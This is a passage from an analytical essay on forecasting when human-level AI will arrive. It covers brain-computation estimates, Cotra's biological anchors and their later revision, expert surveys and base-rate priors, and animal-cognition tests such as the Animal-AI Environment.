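Soon after the discovery of fission, physicists had a measure of how close they were to a chain reaction. It is k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. At k = 2, one fission leads to two, then four, and after 81 doublings there are about as many fissions as there are atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235.

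In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team stacked layers of graphite and uranium and measured the neutrons as the pile grew. They used these measurements to predict which layer would take the neutron multiplication factor, k, past 1. They had a measurable quantity, a threshold and a way to track the remaining gap, and a theory of intelligence would have to supply all three. Someone who compares AI in 2026 to fission in 1939 should therefore say what corresponds to k. Test scores don't correspond to it, because nobody knows which score marks the threshold.

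Even a good theory may not let us predict when a technology will arrive. In the 1950s the engineer John Lawson worked out how hot and dense a fusion fuel must be, and for how long, to release more energy than it consumes. Researchers knew their target, but the hot fuel kept escaping in ways they had not foreseen. Although fission and fusion both came out of the nuclear physics of the 1930s, fission went from discovery to a working reactor in four years, while no power station yet runs on fusion. To choose between them as a model for AI, we would need to know whether AI still faces an obstacle like the one that delayed fusion, and the two sides disagree about that.

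### Counting the brain's operations

Some forecasters have tried to make the analogy with the brain precise by estimating the brain's computing power and asking when computers will match it. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computation needed to do the work of the retina, the part of the brain that researchers understood best, and scaled the figure up to 10¹³ operations per second for the whole brain. He then extended the trend in computing power and predicted that supercomputers would reach this speed around 2010, and that strong AI would arrive at about the same time.

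According to Yudkowsky, supercomputers reached the speed in Moravec's forecast in 2008, so the hardware prediction was very accurate, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec also compared computers with the nervous systems of smaller animals. Yudkowsky objects that if engineers could soon make a computer do whatever an equally powerful brain does, the supercomputers of Moravec's day should have come closer to a spider's vision and agility than they did.

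Estimates of the brain's power also vary widely. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil put it at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, that difference alone moves the predicted date by more than sixteen years.

In 2020 Joe Carlsmith made a more careful estimate for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. One of his methods counts the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between nerve cells. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) cites his figures of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in the brain, each passing a signal 0.1 to 2 times per second, which gives roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations per signal, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second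 would be enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create.

That condition matters because computing power does not guarantee human intelligence even among brains. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, most of them in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. The link between the amount of computation and the level of intelligence, which Bartha would want to see in the source, is therefore weak. Intelligence also depends on how a brain is organised, which a count of operations does not measure.

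### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work in the most influential forecast of this kind. Moravec had asked how much computation it takes to run a mind, but engineers also have to produce one, which for modern AI means training it. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take, using 2020 methods, to train a "transformative" model, one with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's. She then estimated when someone could afford that much computation.

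She started from a brain that performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, because human designs seemed less efficient than the brain. For most of her anchors she then used this formula:

training computation = F × H × N.

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience. H is the effective horizon, roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether the model did well. N is the number of examples needed for training, which grows with the number of parameters, or weights, in the model. Suppose that F is 10¹⁶ and N is 10¹⁵. Training then takes 10³¹ operations if each example requires one second of experience, and 10³⁸ if each requires 10⁷ seconds, or about four months. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

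She did not choose a single comparison with biology. She used six and gave each a probability.

| Anchor | What it compares training with | Typical number of operations | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network on the scale of the brain, with feedback in seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and feedback after years | about 10³³, at one example per parameter | 10% |
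| Medium horizon | A network on the scale of the brain, with feedback in hours or days | between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ | 45% together with the long horizon |
| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | (included above) |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low.

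Some of the inputs to the evolution figure were rough. Cotra supposed that our average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm. About 10²¹ such animals, each performing 10⁴ operations per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, give 10⁴¹ operations. She said she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other, and she thought engineers could probably do much better than evolution. She estimated that training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, took about as much computation as the world's animal brains once performed in less than a second.

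She doubted the lifetime anchor for the opposite reason, arguing that if training a transformative model were that cheap, some wealthy company would probably have done it already. She also noted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had been trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading.

Finally, Cotra estimated when the required computation would become affordable by projecting the price of computing and the amount that companies would spend. She also assumed that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same result with less computation, would halve the amount needed every two to three years. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised the result in *Biological Anchors* (2022) as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. More aggressive assumptions moved the median to about 2040, and more conservative ones to about 2090.

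### Does biology tell engineers what they need?

Yudkowsky rejected the method as well as its inputs. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can chart the first but know little about the other two, and ignorance of either is enough to make the forecast unreliable. The brain shows how much computation evolution's design uses, but engineers may need far more or far less.

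He illustrated this with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that the comparison is useless, and he argued that they use computation just as differently. Similarly, steam engines were more powerful than any bird almost two centuries before the Wrights flew, but engineers still lacked a light enough engine and a way to control the aircraft.

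The energy example shows that sharing a resource is not enough for a good analogy, but it doesn't show that computation is as irrelevant as wattage. AI models reliably improve when developers train them with more computation, and establishing this requires no comparison with the brain. The weak step is taking a number from biology and treating it as the amount of computation at which AI becomes transformative.

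Yudkowsky also argued that such estimates are likely to be too late, because researchers keep finding methods that need less computing power and rarely forget them. Cotra had allowed for this with her halving time, but he thought it understated the change. By his calculation, her rate implied that someone in 2006 could have matched AlphaGo's play using the methods of the time and only 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo used. He found this absurd, since the methods that made AlphaGo possible barely existed then.

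Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of this criticism targeted assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly did not make, such as assumptions about how people would actually develop transformative AI. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had named but defended a more modest use of the method, setting rough limits on when transformative AI might arrive.

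The two positions are closer than they look. If Cotra described one workable route that needs a lot of computation, and researchers tend to find routes that need less, her date is a reasonable guess at how late transformative AI might arrive, but not at how early. Even the late limit depends on her route working, and she gave a 10% chance that 10⁴¹ operations would not be enough.

### Which number went wrong

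By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson published an extended version of her model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In February 2026 Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, asked why many people in the field had come to think even these dates were too late.

He drew on John Crox's comparison of the models' assumptions with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had predicted the growth of spending and the fall in computing prices fairly well. But they had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the data suggested that efficiency had tripled each year. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030.

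Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress toward a transformative model because researchers could not yet aim at one directly, as they had with that narrow test. If efficiency triples each year, the computation needed halves about every seven and a half months. Alexander explains the gap by citing later research that found efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's, where researchers have already made the simple improvements. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

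One wrong rate could distort the forecast so much because its effect compounds. Over ten years, an improvement of 30% a year multiplies to a factor of 14, while tripling every year multiplies to about 59,000. With all inputs combined, the two models had projected that effective computation, which counts both more computing and better algorithms, would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train. From there, reaching 10³⁵ would take about 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one, if the rate stayed constant. In Cotra's model growth slows down later, which is one reason her date was later still.

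If effective computation grows tenfold every year, an anchor that misjudges the computation required by a factor of 1,000 changes the forecast date by only three years. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

He thinks this partly vindicates Cotra. AI has progressed mainly through more computation and measurable gains in efficiency, and the entirely new approach he took Yudkowsky to expect has not appeared. But Yudkowsky was right that the estimate would probably be too late, and efficiency gains were the main reason. The rate of tripling also fits Yudkowsky's complaint about AlphaGo much better than the rate Cotra used.

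However, so far we can check only the model's predictions of spending, prices and efficiency against what happened. We can't yet test its estimate of how much computation transformative AI requires, which is the part that comes from biology. The corrected date of 2030 matches what many people in the field now expect, but this doesn't confirm the estimate, because no one has yet observed transformative AI. If transformative AI needs 10⁴¹ operations, or depends on something other than computation, the corrected model could be as far off as the original.

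The trends in computing and AI in Cotra's model did well, while her biological figures supplied only a sense of scale. That was still useful in 2020 because it gave anyone who was sure that human-level AI would not arrive this century a specific argument to answer, much as Rutherford's mistake is an answer to anyone who relies only on expert dismissal. But anyone who names a year needs evidence about AI itself, because neither the brain nor the history of flight and fission shows how much work is left.

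## Past forecasts, expert surveys and base rates

Since the 1950s, AI researchers have been estimating how much work remains before human-level AI, and many of the dates they named have passed without it. Sceptics often cite these failed forecasts as a reason to doubt any forecast that human-level AI is near. The record can also provide a starting probability, based either on what researchers believe today or on the number of years without success.

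### Early promises

In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth College summer workshop that gave AI its name proposed that ten people could make significant progress in two months. Two years later Herbert Simon, who had taken part, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, forty years after that prediction, in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, one of the workshop's organisers, wrote in 1967 that within a generation researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

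Britain's Science Research Council then asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field as an outsider. His report, published in 1973, found that no part of AI had yet had the major impact its researchers had promised. He put much of the blame on combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must consider multiplies with every step, so methods that work on small problems fail on larger ones. After about twenty-five years of work, the best chess programs played no better than an English county club player. British funding for AI fell sharply afterwards. Lighthill's report was more useful than a list of broken promises because he correctly identified a cause. But that cause applied to programs that searched through possibilities, and AlphaGo later needed much less of that search because it could judge positions.

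The promises continued after Lighthill. In a 2006 review of the field for *Skeptic* magazine, computer scientist Peter Kassan described CYC, a project begun in 1984 to give a computer common sense by typing in facts. Its leader, Douglas Lenat, predicted that by 1994 it would be learning on its own by reading, and that by 2001 it would have human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. His main co-worker left in 1994 and said a year later that people generally viewed CYC as a failed project.

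Famous failed forecasts are a biased sample because people retell them for having failed. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a more systematic study, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, using a collection of 257 public predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts gave similar dates to non-experts, and recent predictions were similar to those that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the old joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before they die, and found no support for it.

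A date about twenty years away is soon enough to interest people and late enough that few will remember to check it. If experts tend to say "twenty years" whether or not human-level AI is near, their forecast has a likelihood ratio close to 1. This weakens the argument from expert forecasts that human-level AI is near, but it gives no reason to think it is far away.

The record is also lopsided, because almost all the failed dates for human-level AI came from optimists. Simon's deadline of 1985 has passed, so we know he was wrong, but someone who said in 1965 that human-level AI would not arrive before 2100 has not been proved wrong. To find sceptics who were wrong, we have to look at narrower forecasts.

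### Sceptical forecasts that failed

In 1997, soon after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go, but a computer did so nineteen years later.

Kassan made a more detailed case. He estimated that the human cortex has about 10¹⁵ synapses. A program that simulated it with one line of code per synapse would be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows, and he put the chance of completing such a project at "effectively zero". Nobody has simulated a human brain, so his prediction has held so far. But he considered the difference between a program and its data unimportant, and it turned out to be crucial. A training algorithm set GPT-3's 175 billion weights automatically, so its developers did not have to write them line by line.

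Kassan also called natural language an insurmountable barrier "thus far". One of his examples was the sentence "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence." If "advocated" becomes "feared", "they" refers to the committee instead of the group. He held that no program could work this out without a knowledge base about committees and marches. By 2020 language models were getting most puzzles of this kind right, although nobody had built them such a knowledge base. They may have absorbed one from their training text, but if so, the barrier was much easier to overcome than he thought.

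Experts have recently made similar errors about test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters about AI's future. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

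GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 problems on the programming test. A system with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about one time in twenty, so luck is a possible but not very likely explanation. The next case does not depend on so few problems. In April and May 2026 the institute asked how long a software task an AI system would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

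Not every group of forecasters underestimated progress. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks as a group and underestimated only revenue growth. Their median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030, which is unusually early. Their accuracy is some reason to take that date more seriously, but it does not confirm it, because someone can predict test scores accurately and still be wrong about what the scores mean. For example, computers became chess champions, as Simon expected, but the programs that did it could only play chess.

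### What researchers say now

The research group AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, questioning AI researchers four times since 2016. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as AI that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than most definitions of human-level AI, because a system that only matched people at every task would not qualify.

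AI Impacts conducted the fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covered 1,580 of them. Their combined answers put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 50%.

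| Year of survey | Even chance of HLMI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The latest answer falls within Armstrong and Sotala's range of 15 to 25 years, but the predicted year moved nineteen years earlier in eight years. If researchers were repeating the old habit of always saying "twenty years", it would have moved later with every survey. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when the public release of ChatGPT showed researchers what language models could do.

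The trend is only weak evidence that the next survey will give an even earlier date. A researcher who expects to revise her date in a particular direction should revise it now, so a long run of revisions in one direction would suggest that researchers react too slowly to evidence. But there have been only three revisions, and one was tiny. The answers were also more than eighteen months old when AI Impacts published them.

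The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

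The 2050 date is therefore a conditional median, which leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including that chance lowers the experts' probability for 2050 to about 80% × 50%, or 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is about 2057, interpolating linearly between the dates for 50% and 75%. These figures are approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Still, the headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" makes their forecast seem about seven years earlier than it is.

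Other sources give earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the central estimates from prediction markets and models of computing power fall in the 2030s. On Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, the median in late July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To count as weakly general, a system must, among other things, do well on a college entrance exam in mathematics and master an old video game. To count as the first general AI system, it must also be able to assemble a model car.

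### How the wording moves the date by decades

AI Impacts asks some researchers about HLMI and others about "full automation of labor", which it defines as when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2024 survey, the second group gave full automation a 50% chance by 2098, 56 years later than the first group's date for HLMI. The gap was larger in 2023, when the date for full automation was 2116.

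This gap is very hard to explain by the definitions. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that full automation takes longer because businesses must also deploy the machines, but the definition covers only whether the machines could be built. Some researchers may have read deployment into the question anyway. Those asked about occupations also had to consider particular jobs first, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of more obstacles. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts itself says the reason for such a large gap is unclear.

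The form of the question also affects the answers. In what AI Impacts calls the fixed-years form, researchers give the probability that something will happen within a set number of years, such as the 10, 20 and 50 years in the questionnaire published by AI Impacts (2022). In the fixed-probabilities form, they give the years by which the probability will reach set levels. The fixed-years form has tended to produce later dates, although a person with settled beliefs would give matching answers to both.

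Analysts have to make further choices to turn the answers into a single date. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent supplies only three pairs of years and probabilities. An analyst has to fit a curve through them and then combine everyone's curves. A researcher who was asked in 2024 about the next 50 years gave no probability for any year after 2074, so for her a date like 2098 comes partly from the shape of the fitted curve. The result also depends on how the analyst combines the curves. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2035 at 2%, 10% and 90%, the median is 10% but the mean is 34%.

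An earlier question from the Forecasting Research Institute had a different problem. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress at the end of 2030, then reported the answers as probabilities. A panelist who is certain that a quarter of her colleagues will choose "rapid progress" should answer 25%, even if she thinks there is no chance that progress will be rapid. The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The AGI question of 2026 asks for a probability, but it is the probability that a panel will agree on something, and the panel could be slow to agree.

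The surveys still show that AI researchers as a group do not regard human-level AI within twenty years as far-fetched. But two questions that should have nearly the same answer produced answers 56 years apart. This means that many respondents do not have a stable date in mind, so the difference between 2042 and 2050 is too unreliable to support an argument.

### Counting the years of failure

Another approach ignores opinions and counts failures. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the eighteenth-century French mathematician, proposed a rule for predicting an event from its record alone. If it has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it happens in the next trial is:

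(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial all values of that chance between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

Suppose that each year since the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 is a trial. By 2026 there have been 70 failures, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/72 and the chance of failure is 71/72. If that year fails too, the chance that the following one fails is 72/73, and so on. The chance that all of the next ten years fail is:

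71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81,

because every number between the first and the last cancels. The chance of success within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%.

Calendar years may be the wrong unit for counting trials, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Suppose we count units of research effort instead, and the next decade will contain twice as much effort as all previous years combined. After n failed trials, the chance of at least one success in the next 2n is 2n / (3n + 1), which is about two thirds for any large n. Steady growth in effort of about 12% a year would be enough for this scenario, because cumulative effort would then triple every ten years.

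But if effort had grown steadily at that rate, the method would have produced the same forecast in every past decade. Someone who used it in 1976 would have put the chance of success by 1986 at about two thirds. They would have put the chance of five failed decades in a row at only (1/3)⁵, or 0.4%, but that is what happened. Either effort did not grow so steadily, or the method greatly underestimates the difficulty of human-level AI.

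In 2021 Tom Davidson, who later extended Cotra's model, pointed out that Laplace's rule starts with too high a probability for such an ambitious technology. In 1956, with no trials yet, the rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The starting probability also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. With monthly trials, the rule would give a 50% chance of success in the first month.

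Davidson kept the method of updating on failures but chose a more realistic chance for the first trial. He called the result a "semi-informative prior", because it uses a little information about what kind of project AI is but ignores how well AI systems have been doing. To set the first-trial chance he looked at several reference classes, such as how often serious research fields achieve ambitious goals and how often mathematicians settle notable conjectures. For calendar years he favoured about 1 in 300. If the chance for the first year is 1/N, the chance of success in the next m years after n failures is:

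m / (N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2. The table gives the chance for the ten years after 2026, counting calendar years since 1956.

| Chance in the first year | Chance of success in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% |

Someone who initially put the chance of achieving strong AI in the first year at 1 in 1,000 should barely change their estimate after seventy years of failure, because they would not have expected success by now. The harder sceptics thought the problem was at the start, the less they can infer from the long record of failure.

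Davidson also measured trials in research effort and computing power. Both have grown quickly, so these measures give higher probabilities. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%, and about 20% by 2100. Someone who starts from 8% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11.5 to reach even odds. That evidence has to come from what AI systems can do, which Davidson deliberately left out of the prior.

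### Can expert agreement fix the starting probability?

Pigliucci and Boudry wanted to judge a claim's plausibility, before anyone argues for it, by what the relevant experts agree on. With human-level AI, it is hard to say who those experts are. Researchers who publish on machine learning know how the systems work, but few have a tested record of forecasting. Superforecasters have one, and most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). But the tournament's questions were about geopolitics and could be resolved fairly soon, so skill at answering them may not carry over to forecasting a technology decades away.

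Even a single panel mixes several kinds of expertise. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, of whom only 63 were computer scientists. The rest were 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff at policy think tanks. An economist may judge better than a computer scientist what it would take to automate a job, but the panel's median forecast depends on how many of each the organisers invited.

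Results also differ between polls of researchers. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. About two thirds therefore thought that AGI exists or will exist within five years. Yet 52.4% said that reaching AGI will take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 of the 103 must have held both views. The sample is small, and the poll defined AGI as handling only a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. This definition probably explains part of the difference from AI Impacts, whose respondents had to imagine machines that beat people at everything.

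The people who know the newest AI systems best often have the most to gain from what others believe about those systems. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Both groups accepted that AI might improve itself, but the academics were more sceptical that this would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may know something the academics do not, or they may have convinced themselves that their employers' plans will work. Academics can have a stake too, if their reputations depend on a rival approach. A survey that under-represents either group would be biased, and AI Impacts may have accidentally run one. Portfolio notes that the AI Impacts sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies,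 because these companies now publish less at the venues from which the names were drawn.

Testimony from someone with a stake in the claim is weaker evidence, but it is still evidence. If a company's chief executive would say "AGI within three years" with probability 90% if it were true and 60% if it were false, her statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises a listener's estimate from 20% to about 27%. If an expert with no stake would say it with probabilities of 60% and 20%, the ratio is 3 and the estimate rises from 20% to about 43%. A thousand such statements are not independent, because researchers read the same papers and try the same chatbots.

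When experts are split like this, their opinions give a range of starting probabilities instead of one. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply about a 20% chance by 2039, so anyone starting from their figure needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 to reach even odds for that year. The AI Impacts researchers already give even odds by 2042, and the AI Futures Project's participants gave even odds for 2030. A person anywhere in this range can cite some group of experts, but cannot fairly demand that everyone else start from the same probability. The rule still places some burden on extreme claims. Someone who starts from the AI Impacts figure would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to justify giving human-level AI either a 1% or a 99% chance by 2042.

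## Animal cognition tests given to trained agents

Sceptics often argue that human-level AI must be a long way off because no machine can yet match a rat or a crow. In 2024, for example, Yann LeCun said that the leading AI systems were less intelligent than a house cat. Such comparisons are about behaviour, unlike estimates of the brain's computing power, so researchers can test them by giving machines the tasks that psychologists give to animals.

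### The ladder assumption

Even if no machine can match a rat, human-level AI could still be near. To conclude that it is distant, one must also assume that mental abilities lie on a single scale, with worms near the bottom, rats and crows higher up and people at the top, and that machines have to move up it in order.

Biology gives little support to the idea that species can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. The lineages of rats and crows have kept evolving since they split from ours, so these animals are not unfinished humans. Each species has become good at what its way of life requires. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, hides tens of thousands of seeds in autumn and finds many of them months later, which few people could do. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) point out that a very social bird such as a crow and a mostly solitary sea animal such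 as an octopus need such different information that researchers have to assess them differently. They also object that the goal of "human-level" performance presupposes a single dimension. Yet they write that today's AI falls short of biological organisms, "let alone humans", which seems to put humans at the top of a single scale. They could avoid the tension by saying that AI falls short on many dimensions at once.

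Machines are even harder than animals to rank on a single scale of intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not have found food in a maze, as a rat can.

A weaker version of the assumption is more plausible, which is that some abilities depend on others, so a system that lacks the basic ones may be unable to acquire the rest. Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020), in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, hold that animal tasks test the basic abilities that underlie our common-sense understanding of the everyday world, such as predicting where a moving object will go. Long before children learn algebra, they learn that hidden objects still exist. But this is the order in which people learn, and language models learned to solve olympiad mathematics problems in a different way.

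The strength of the sceptic's evidence depends on whether machines must acquire abilities in a fixed order. Suppose an observer thinks human-level AI has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and then learns that machines fail a test that rats pass. With a fixed order, the probability of such a failure might be 10% if human-level AI is near and 80% if it is not, so her estimate should drop to about 3%. If abilities can arrive in any order, the probabilities might be 60% and 80%, so her estimate should drop only to about 16%.

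The failure does count against the claim that human-level AI is already here. People can find hidden food, so a system that can't is not human-level, whatever else it can do.

### How to misjudge a mind

Comparative cognition, the experimental study of animal minds across species, has a history of misleading tests that goes back more than a century. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) argue that AI researchers should learn from two kinds of mistake: crediting a subject with an ability it lacks, and denying it an ability it has.

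Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed if he could not see the questioner or if the questioner did not know the answer. People tensed as Hans tapped and relaxed slightly when he reached the right number, and he had learned to stop at that moment. His owner gave these cues without realising it. Image-recognition networks have given a similar false impression of ability. Some identify objects as accurately as people do, but small changes that no person would notice can make such a network label a picture of the Alps as a dog. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz conclude that these networks rely mostly on superficial features such as texture.

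Tests can also underestimate an animal's abilities, as early tests of object permanence, the ability to keep track of an object that has gone out of sight, seem to have done with dogs. In the invisible displacement task, an experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs don't reliably look behind the screen, so early researchers concluded that they could not follow a hidden object. Later experiments found that the container was distracting them, and studies using other measures suggest that dogs do have object permanence. Language models had a comparable problem with arithmetic. They process text in chunks that may contain several digits, and they add large numbers much better when researchers reduce the effect of this chunking.

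In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule to keep people from crediting animals with abilities they lack. Morgan's canon says that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. This places the burden of proof on whoever credits the animal with the more impressive ability. Applying the canon to Clever Hans leads to the right conclusion, but someone who applied it to the early dog experiments would have stopped investigating too soon. The canon also assumes that we can rank faculties as higher and lower, and the simpler explanation is not always the more probable one. When a chimpanzee does what a person would do in the same situation, their shared ancestry is some reason to suspect a shared cause. The canon is easier to defend for machines because they have no ancestry in common with us.

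In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to comparisons between people and machines. Competence is the ability a system has, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. A pupil who knows the answer may still fail because the print is too small to read. Firestone argued that a fair comparison should put similar limits on both sides or adapt the task to each.

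Researchers can also misjudge the humans in a comparison. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" in 2013 for the habit of judging animals against an exaggerated picture of human ability. In 2002 biologists reported that a crow had bent a piece of wire into a hook to reach food. Children do not reliably think of bending the wire until they are eight to ten years old. In the trap-tube task, the subject has to push food along a tube without letting it fall into a trap. Some human adults avoided the trap even when the experimenters had put it on top of the tube, where nothing could fall into it. If an animal had done the same, researchers might have concluded that animals do not understand gravity.

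### The Animal-AI Environment

AI researchers seldom run tests like these. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) distinguishes measuring how well a system does a particular task, which is the usual practice, from testing what it can do or learn to do. Like Chollet, he thinks a task score partly reflects knowledge the designers built in, so one could say that Deep Blue's designers defeated Kasparov.

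The Animal-AI Environment is an attempt to test abilities instead. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated three-dimensional arena with a tiled floor and four walls, 40 times as wide as the agent. The agent, the learning system under test, controls a ball. It receives its own speed and the view from the ball's position as a grid of coloured pixels. At each step it can move forwards, backwards or not at all, and turn six degrees left, six degrees right or not at all, which gives nine possible actions. It can push objects and climb ramps, but it cannot grasp objects or jump.

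Coloured balls stand in for food. A green one adds points and ends the test, a yellow one adds points and usually lets the test continue, and a red one takes points away and ends it. Red patches of floor also end the test, and orange ones take points away for as long as the agent stays on them. The agent loses a little of its score at every step, which encourages speed, much as hunger does in a laboratory animal. To pass, it must finish above a score the designers set for the task. They build the tasks from walls, tunnels, ramps and boxes, and can turn off the lights so that the agent sees only black.

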